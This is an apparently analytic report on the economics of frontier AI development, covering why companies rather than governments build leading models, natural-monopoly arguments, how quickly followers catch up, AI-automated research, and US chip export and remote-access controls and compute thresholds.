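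Investors covered most of the gap, starting well before there was a successful product. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Google and Meta could pay for their labs out of advertising profits. The companies could raise money because investors and parent companies expected the models to sell, and because a company can offer a share of the eventual profits. A university can't offer such a share, and a public research agency normally has no reason to.

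Anthropic's results for 2026 look much more like Marciniak's cycle. In the first half of the year, its revenue of $16.29 billion was about 1.8 times its total compute bill. After paying the cost of serving customers, it kept about 85% of its revenue, up from 12% a year earlier. Sacra reports positive operating cash flow of $6.6 billion for the first nine months. But revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, as the company bought expensive short-term capacity.

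Outside money still matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. A company with that much in reserve can order chips long before it knows whether customers will pay for them.

### Why governments did not build their own

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urged the US government to double non-defence funding for AI research every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. Actual funding in 2025 was roughly $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a note from the Washington think tank CSIS. The recommended sum for 2025 would have equalled OpenAI's computing bill for that year, and the sum for 2026 would have been less than two thirds of what OpenAI plans to spend. The commission was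 also asking for money for AI research in general, not for a public competitor to OpenAI.

Governments have paid for projects on this scale before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's prices. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion by 1973, or roughly $250 billion in today's prices. Each took around 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. Epoch AI's figures imply a US GDP of about $33 trillion, so 0.4% would now be about $130 billion, more than twice what OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026.

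CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a much cheaper precedent. Its member states contribute in proportion to their national income, and its budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. A budget that size would have covered a leading AI lab's computing costs in the late 2010s, but it would now cover only a few percent of OpenAI's.

Private companies also did much of the work on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Grumman built the lunar lander. But the government chose the goal, paid for the work and controlled the result. It was also the only possible customer for an atomic bomb, and no private buyer would have paid for the Moon landing. CERN's discoveries have no obvious buyer either. Language models have private customers, so a government that wants one can buy access without paying the full cost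 of developing it.

The wartime and space projects also had clear goals and faced urgent competition. In 2018, nobody could say what a billion-dollar language model would be able to do, so it would have been hard to persuade a legislature to fund one.

Several features of government made a public project harder still:

- **Annual budgets.** The president sent the fiscal 2026 request to Congress in May 2025, for a year that ended in September 2026. Companies plan ahead as well, and Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12–18 months earlier. The difference is that a company can enlarge an order when demand rises, without waiting for a vote.
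- **Pay.** The main federal salary scale stops just below $200,000, while Ahmed and Wahed describe AI scientists who earn millions. Only about 2% of the new AI PhDs in 2024, nine people, went to work for government. But the Manhattan Project got round civil-service pay by having the University of California run Los Alamos under contract, and most US national laboratories still work in a similar way.
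- **Procurement.** Standard government purchasing works best when an agency can specify a product and compare bids. A series of open-ended training runs fits this badly, although agencies do have more flexible contracts for research.
- **No single customer.** Most federal research supports the missions of separate agencies, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Twelve departments and agencies report AI research, from the military to the Department of Agriculture, and their combined request for fiscal 2026 was $2.8 billion. None of them has the job of building a general-purpose model, in the way that NASA had the job of reaching the Moon.

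The biggest of these obstacles was probably that no agency was responsible for the work. The government had found ways around low pay and rigid contracts in the 1940s, once it had decided what it wanted.

There is also direct evidence that the US government now prefers private development. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress, describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The research it lists covers basic methods, security, datasets, test environments and standards, but no public frontier model. CSIS wants more public research money, yet it also welcomes the surge in private investment because of the scale industry brings. Both statements were made when the companies were already far ahead, so they are good evidence of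 current policy but can't show that anyone in government deliberately chose private development in 2017 or 2019.

### China

Any explanation based on a lack of public money should be hard to apply to China. Private AI investment there was only $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. But Lynch (2026) warns in *Inside the AI Index* that the private figure understates Chinese spending, because the state also invests through government guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return while serving official priorities. These funds put an estimated $912 billion into various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023.

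A few years ago it looked as though public institutions might play a larger role in China. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations had trained a notable share of the large models built outside industry. They singled out the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored lab, for its unrivalled funding and compute.

Companies have since taken over in China too. Alibaba produced more notable models in 2025 than any other Chinese organisation. DeepSeek and Tsinghua University tied for second with four each, but universities produced so few models alone that Tsinghua must have built at least three of its four with outside partners. The Beijing academy doesn't appear among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart for the year.

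A state that is willing to invest heavily in technology may leave companies to build the models. In China, Alibaba and ByteDance already had engineers, data centres and profitable internet businesses, much as Google did, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The government's guidance funds are designed to invest in businesses, so more state money doesn't necessarily mean more state labs. But private ownership is weaker evidence of private control in China than elsewhere, because the government has many other ways to influence a company.

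The $912 billion is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all industries over 24 years. That averages about $38 billion a year, less than OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026, and nobody has published a reliable figure for AI's share. China's experience shows that public money doesn't automatically produce public frontier models, but China hasn't tried to outspend the leading labs, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a state did.

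### Which claims explain the outcome

Capability depends on compute, which helps explain why so few organisations can compete at the frontier, but not why they are companies. Capability would depend on compute just as much if governments had built the leading models. Universities can't afford the compute, and it moves further out of their reach every year, but the US government could afford it, since it has paid for larger projects relative to its economy.

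Saying that governments did not pay for the most capable models mostly describes the outcome rather than explaining it. The American government had the money but no agency responsible for building them, and it had less reason to create such an agency once companies began selling good models. The Chinese state invested heavily in technology, but companies still ended up in the lead there.

The commercial explanation accounts for the most, provided it refers to expected sales rather than current ones. Investors and profitable parent companies paid for compute years before customers covered the cost. They didn't need a public mission or a legislature's approval, so OpenAI's computing budget could grow more than 1,600-fold in nine years. The companies' advantage over governments therefore depends on investors remaining confident, at least until revenue can pay for the compute the companies have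 already ordered. Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026.

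## Whether the costs leave room for only a few developers

Anthropic and OpenAI can only afford such large compute bills if they spread them over many customers. A smaller lab that wants an equally capable model has to spread a similar bill over fewer customers, so it must charge more or lose money. Some economists conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. If they are right, the costs of the technology cause concentration, which would return even if a regulator broke up the leading companies.

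### Natural monopoly and expensive entry

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all the demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would cost a lot without delivering more water.

A market can be very expensive to enter without being a natural monopoly. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion but can supply only a tenth of the customers. Few people could afford to start a firm that builds one, but the market needs ten factories whoever owns them, and ten firms can run them about as cheaply as one.

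Suppose an AI developer spends F to develop a model, sells Q units of output and spends c to serve each unit. Its average cost per unit is then F/Q + c. The developer pays F once, however many customers it has, so the average cost falls towards c as Q grows.

In a hypothetical market, a model costs $10 billion to develop, serving a million tokens costs $2, and customers want 10 billion units of a million tokens each. If one firm serves the whole market, its development cost is $1 per unit, so its average cost is $3. If two firms each develop a model and split the market equally, each spreads $10 billion over only 5 billion units, and the average cost is $4. The table also shows how these averages change when serving costs more or demand is larger.

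| Cost of serving a unit | Demand (units) | Average cost, one firm | Average cost, two equal firms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10 billion | $3.00 | $4.00 | 33% |
| $8 | 10 billion | $9.00 | $10.00 | 11% |
| $2 | 100 billion | $2.10 | $2.20 | 5% |

The second developer adds $10 billion in every row, so all three markets are natural monopolies by the strict definition. But competition can push down prices and improve the models, which may be worth an extra 5% or 11%. The argument for a single firm is strong only if development costs a lot compared with serving the whole market.

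Anthropic's costs leave room for only a few developers, since training, research and internal use took about two thirds or more of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. If a second lab had done the same research and taken half of Anthropic's customers, the two labs together would have spent roughly two thirds more on compute than Anthropic did alone.

An important limit of the comparison with water pipes is that a lab chooses how much research to do, whereas engineers can calculate how much pipe a city needs. Labs do more research when their rivals do, so a larger market may lead to bigger research budgets rather than more firms.

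### The case for a few firms

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made the natural monopoly argument when GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, was well ahead of its rivals. They argued that training several large models for the same tasks duplicates this cost, so a single producer would be efficient in principle but would also gain substantial market power. They also expected large economies of scope, meaning that one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms can. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a company that has paid for it can enter another line of business cheaply.

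Their argument also relies on scarce inputs. Early entrants can secure chips, data and experienced engineers before later ones arrive. Learning to build a frontier model takes years, so a new lab often has to hire people from the leaders and pay them more to move. Labs have also become more secretive, and OpenAI did not disclose even the size of GPT-4. These obstacles make entry harder, but they don't make it cheaper for one firm to supply the market than for two. A shortage of engineers hinders new entrants whether there is one established lab or four.

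Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could reduce the number of firms further. Google designs its own chips, trains models partly on data from its own services and builds those models into Gmail. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of the earlier paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn that such companies could deny rivals essential inputs or access to customers. They also note that integration can lower prices, because the company doesn't add a separate profit margin at every stage. Marciniak adds that several competing models may still depend on the same chip supplier or cloud company.

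Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until only one or a few remained and could charge monopoly prices. Economies of scale, network effects, user data and customers' reluctance to switch all contributed. AI models have similar economies of scale but much weaker network effects, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. Conversations with users provide training data, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this data is the main reason models improve.

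The number of developers a market can support depends on how much customers pay above the cost of serving them. If the price in the invented example is $6 and serving costs $2, customers pay $40 billion more than it costs to serve them, enough to cover four development budgets of $10 billion each. If development costs double, the market supports only two developers unless demand doubles too. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year. They also expected the market to grow quickly, and couldn't say whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

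### Entry, prices and margins

Newcomers caught up with GPT-4. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 labs had models ranked above the original version on a leaderboard based on people's votes. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market.

Few people can spend as much as Musk, however, and several smaller companies stopped competing. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for all three deals.

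The remaining companies' best models had similar scores in March 2026. On the same kind of leaderboard, Stanford HAI reports 1,503 points for Anthropic's best model, 1,481 for OpenAI's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's. A model with a lead of D points should win a vote with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61%. All three models can handle many everyday requests, so these votes probably understate the differences on harder work. Still, the scores suggest that no lab is far ahead of its competitors.

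Prices are more ambiguous evidence. OpenAI cut the cost of generating the same amount of output by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, and many observers in 2024 thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Korinek and Vipra describe this as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price is about equal to marginal cost. Customers benefit, but no firm recovers its fixed costs. Very low prices can therefore be an early stage of a shake-out, as they were with the platforms.

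Since then, Anthropic at least has moved well away from that position. In the first half of 2026, it kept 85% of its revenue after paying the costs of serving customers. That left nearly $14 billion, about twice what its research compute cost, before salaries and other expenses. Its margin rose while it still had several strong competitors, so a frontier developer evidently doesn't need a monopoly to earn money for research.

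A shortage of compute may explain part of the margin. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, although it warns that the two are hard to compare. Rental prices for AI chips rose around 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Higher rents raise c, which weakens the natural monopoly argument. But they favour labs that reserved chips early, so a shortage can keep newcomers out even as economies of scale matter less.

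Anthropic also spends most of its margin. thezvi cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $16.8 billion, and attributes that quarter's slower growth partly to Anthropic's models falling behind in practical quality. This is one blogger's reading of one quarter, but it suggests that customers will switch when a rival has a better model. If so, a lab that cut its research budget to increase its profits might soon lose them.

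### How quickly followers catch up

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that the training compute required falls threefold a year and another, covering every stage of training, that it falls tenfold. At constant chip prices, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years at the slower rate and $10 million at the faster one.

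The leaders can use the same improvements and may benefit more from them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over three years, those rates compound to a 3.4-fold gain for a small developer and a nearly 16-fold gain for a large one.

The paper's appendix uses an extreme case to show how a method that the whole industry knows about can still widen the gap between labs. Capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a discovery raises A from 10 to 100. A small lab with T = 10 stays at a capability of 10 × 10 = 100 because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithm, while a lab with T = 100 goes from 1,000 to 10,000. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave this starkly, but the gap can still widen.

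Open-weight models lag the best closed models by about four months. That gap is equivalent to eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and is slightly wider than in October 2025. Stanford HAI also finds a wider gap on its leaderboard, with the best closed model 3.3% ahead in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The closed labs have therefore regained some of their lead, but a few months is still a short lead for a product that costs billions.

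Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can sell access to the model, and competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. A closed lab then has to recover its development costs from customers who will pay extra for something better or more convenient. Some developers don't need to recover these costs from model sales. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Companies like this can stay in a market that looks too small to support them on model revenue alone.

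Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained this way. Distillation lowers a follower's F because buying outputs from a stronger model can be much cheaper than repeating the research behind it. But someone has to build the stronger model first, and its owner can restrict access or delay its release. The size of the lag doesn't show how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation rather than their own research.

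The evidence so far fits a small group of frontier labs with many followers much better than it fits a single dominant firm. Vipra and Korinek allowed for this in 2023, when they predicted one or a few leading producers with intense competition behind them, and their prediction about the followers has held up well. The economies of scale they describe are real but haven't produced a monopoly, and the lead has changed hands many times since GPT-4.

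### Whether automated research lets a leader pull away

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could change this. A lab with a better internal model can do research faster and so improve its next model sooner than its rivals. If further progress doesn't become too difficult, its lead grows with each generation.

According to thezvi, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, the core of the business plan in its prospectus and warns that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is good evidence of what Anthropic believes, but a prospectus also has to give investors a reason to pay for more research.

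Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" is the second-highest level. It means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large chunks under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

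Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Nobody outside the company can easily check the result. Public benchmarks can't replace the index because they can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out.

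Even an accurate index wouldn't measure speed. Claude writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that stay slow limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If 26% of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other work, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

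Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

- **Algorithmic efficiency with respect to research effort.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so they use a value of 1.
- **Capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.** They use 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute.
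- **Research effort with respect to capability.** They have almost no direct evidence for this value.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if 6.5 times the unknown elasticity is more than 1, so the elasticity has to be above about 0.15. Given how capability is defined, this means each extra point on the index must increase research effort by about 15%.

One estimate puts the actual increase in productivity at about 9% per point. It comes from spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff have reported from using Claude over the 16 points Claude gained between February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and the release of Opus 4.8. With that figure, the product of the three elasticities is a little under 0.6.

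This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, and research effort still triples, the first elasticity is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They cite a survey of technical workers in which the top of the range is a twofold gain, which would mean only about 4% a point. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it used to. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and the return to research is lower if inputs grow faster than results. Feedback probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but these numbers are too uncertain to rule it out, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

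A leader could pull away even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but strong feedback wouldn't give any lab an advantage if they all had equally good tools. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between firms could become large differences in power, though they don't model competing firms.

Their figures allow a rough calculation. With a 9% gain per point, a lab that is eight points ahead gets about twice as much research effort from the same staff and chips as a lab that uses only its own weaker model. With a 4% gain, it gets about 1.4 times as much. But the weaker lab's engineers can often pay to use the leader's released models, and in that case the leader's advantage comes only from models it hasn't released. This advantage matters more the longer a lab uses a model internally before selling access.

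Automated researchers also need chips, both to run and to do experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If experiments limit the pace of research, a small lab couldn't catch up by copying the leader's research agents. The labs with the most chips would benefit most from automation, although the need for experiments would slow the leader too.

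According to a comparison Epoch AI published on 1 June 2026, open-weight models have fallen only slightly further behind closed ones since October 2025, so there is little sign so far that closed labs are pulling away. But the share of Anthropic's research done by Claude was still rising at that point, and any effect on the gap would probably appear only in models released later.

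## Advanced chips as a point of control

Every lab that wants to grow needs advanced chips, and two stages of the chip supply chain each depend on a single company. Those two companies and the chip designers they supply can affect which labs grow fastest, and a government with authority over them can affect which countries' labs do. The United States has used that authority since 2022, most recently in a November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

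### Where the supply chain narrows

The narrowest bottleneck in chip production is lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), a study of how governments could use compute to regulate AI, reports that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines can make some advanced chips, but with a significant loss of efficiency.

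TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, uses ASML's machines. The main exception is Huawei, which US export rules cut off from TSMC, so it relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC. TSMC's new plants in the United States, which began operating in 2025, reduce the danger that a single earthquake or blockade would stop production, but production still depends on TSMC.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits in stacks beside the processor. An H100 needs five working stacks, so a memory shortage limits the supply of finished chips even when there are plenty of processors. If TSMC makes a million processors and the memory companies supply enough stacks for 700,000, only 700,000 chips can ship.

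Chip design is less concentrated. According to Epoch AI data cited by Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips made up about 64% of the world's AI computing power in the third quarter of 2025, down from 78% in early 2024. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only begin in 2024. Google and Amazon supply most of the rest, and Huawei's share is small but growing. The often-quoted figure of more than 90% for Nvidia is older and counts only graphics processors (GPUs), so it leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

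Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that sells it the finished hardware. Designing its own chips has made Google less dependent on Nvidia, but it still needs TSMC and the memory makers. Meta and Microsoft have their own chips too, but produce far fewer of them, according to Epoch AI.

### Who gets the chips first

When chips are scarce, the supplier decides which orders to fill first. Suppose two labs each have 500,000 chips and each orders another million, but the supplier can deliver only a million in total that year. If it divides them equally, each lab ends the year with 1 million chips. If it fills one lab's order first, that lab ends the year with 1.5 million and the other still has 500,000, even if both were willing to pay the same price.

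An AI lab that cannot get enough advanced chips cannot easily switch suppliers, and higher prices do not quickly increase supply because new factories take years to build. Sastry and colleagues found that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders. A supplier can also favour one customer by offering earlier delivery or a newer generation of chip, without refusing anyone else.

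Nvidia's response to the November 2026 rule shows that a supplier may lose little by turning customers away. The investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the backlog of demand for its newest chips would keep total revenue from suffering. She had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but her claim and the forecast could both be true if other customers buy the chips that Chinese tenants would have used.

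Nvidia doesn't publish how it ranks orders, so outsiders can't tell how often it favours one lab over another. Google's conflict of interest is easier to see. It designs TPUs, owns DeepMind and supplies Anthropic, which planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Each TPU Google sells to Anthropic brings in money but also strengthens a competitor. Anthropic's purchases from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX make it somewhat less dependent on Google, though TSMC makes most of those chips as well as the TPUs.

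Governments have also begun to decide who gets advanced chips first. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in January 2026, it required that exports not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Shipments to China and Macau also could not exceed half of the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

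### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it a practical thing to regulate.

**Detectability** means that outsiders can find large concentrations of chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. Regulators can use satellite images and power records to work out who can train a large model. Satellite images don't show what a data centre is training, or even whether it is running AI, so regulators need that information from the operator. Training would also be harder to detect if it became practical to spread it across many small sites.

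**Excludability** means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A government can block a shipment of chips or order a cloud company to close an account. Algorithms are harder to restrict because downloading one doesn't take it away from anyone else, and the original publisher can't get it back. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

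Because chips are **quantifiable**, regulators can write rules with numerical thresholds. They can count chips, look up their speed and calculate how much training the chips could do in a month, but they can't do a similar calculation for engineers. Governments also can't restrict what people know without interfering with basic freedoms.

Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, a government has fewer companies to supervise. A rule that binds TSMC affects nearly every designer of leading AI chips. A rule about training data would have to cover many more people, because files are easy to copy.

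The study rates the other ingredients of AI in the same way. These ratings are the judgement of its nineteen authors rather than measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
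| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The row for trained models shows why Sastry and colleagues want governments to act during development. Running a single copy of a model takes few chips, and a thief can copy the weights, so a regulator could easily miss a dangerous use. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues still treat compute as one tool among several, and they expect that rules on how people use AI will also be necessary.

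### Export controls on chips and the tools to make them

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, first restricted AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened both sets of rules a year later. The bureau said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

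These rules apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses all three. Washington also relies on the Dutch government, which issues the export licences for ASML's machines.

A foundry can't always tell who will end up with the chips it makes, because a controlled company can order through an intermediary. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list, or other evidence overcomes the presumption. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome it. Holland & Knight's *Controls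 In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in Israel, among other countries, can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them. This means a rule about China also makes it harder for start-ups in those countries than for established American designers to compete in chip design.

Many parties have to agree before a controlled chip such as Nvidia's H200 reaches its buyer. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar processors, but since January 2026 it has reviewed them case by case. Buyers must pass compliance checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which then incur a 25% tariff.

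By 11 May 2026, the bureau had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200 and AMD MI325X chips to companies with links to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures cited in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries were approved for 150,000, twice as many as Alibaba. The approved chips have roughly twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Chinese customers had bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022.

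Most of the H200 chips bound for mainland China probably haven't arrived. Financial Express cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter before the halt, and that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping. Washington, Beijing and Nvidia can each stop these sales alone.

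### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as export controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there served Chinese tenants. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

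Identity checks on cloud customers are meant to close this gap. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting when a foreign customer rented enough compute to train a very large model, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the November 2026 rule, the checks cover where a customer's ultimate parent company is based and how much compute the customer can use, rather than what it trains.

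Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 1e25 FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The limit is therefore low enough that a company renting just under it could not train a frontier model on those chips.

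A chip seller must ask a foreign data centre about its customers and keep records of the answers. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. If the data centre won't give enough information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also covers chips already installed, because a data centre needs a licence if it later takes on a Chinese customer above the limit. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain one.

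A company could apparently get around the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, because the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources. Chips spread out this way would be of little use for one giant training run, which needs a fast network between them, but they would work well for answering users' requests or for small experiments. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts or products, and an operator may find it hard to confirm that a customer runs nothing else.

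The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance saying that the bureau's regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this kind of authority. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already barred such services. If a court disagrees, Congress would have to pass a law to restore the control.

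The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. An American hyperscaler can therefore add capacity in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption makes sense for preventing diversion, since the US government can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, but it also strengthens the firms that already own most of the world's AI compute.

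### What a compute threshold can and can't catch

Governments also use compute to decide which models need special attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Biden's executive order, since revoked, also used 1e26, with a lower threshold of 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

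A compute threshold has a practical advantage over a capability test because developers can estimate the compute before training begins, so they know in advance whether the rules will apply. Small companies don't have to consider the rules at all. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* describes compute as a useful proxy for deciding which systems should have extra tests. Outsiders can't always check how much compute a developer used, though, and estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of California's threshold.

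Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today will take 1.1e25 in two years and 3.7e24 in three. By then it would be below even the European threshold, though it could do just as much harm. At the faster estimate of tenfold a year, it would drop below that threshold soon after the first year.

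Regulators can change the threshold, and the European Commission can do so without a new act of parliament, but they have to decide what it is for. To keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability, they would have to lower it each year and regulate more developers. To cover only the leading models, they would have to raise it as training runs grow. Sastry and colleagues mostly have the second purpose in mind, since the most capable models tend to show new abilities first. Covering those models gives governments some warning before the same ability becomes cheap to develop, but no way of controlling it afterwards.

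Training compute also leaves out the compute used at inference. Letting a reasoning model work for longer, or running a smaller model many times and choosing the best result, can improve answers without adding to the training total. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a regulator using training compute alone would have ranked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, higher.

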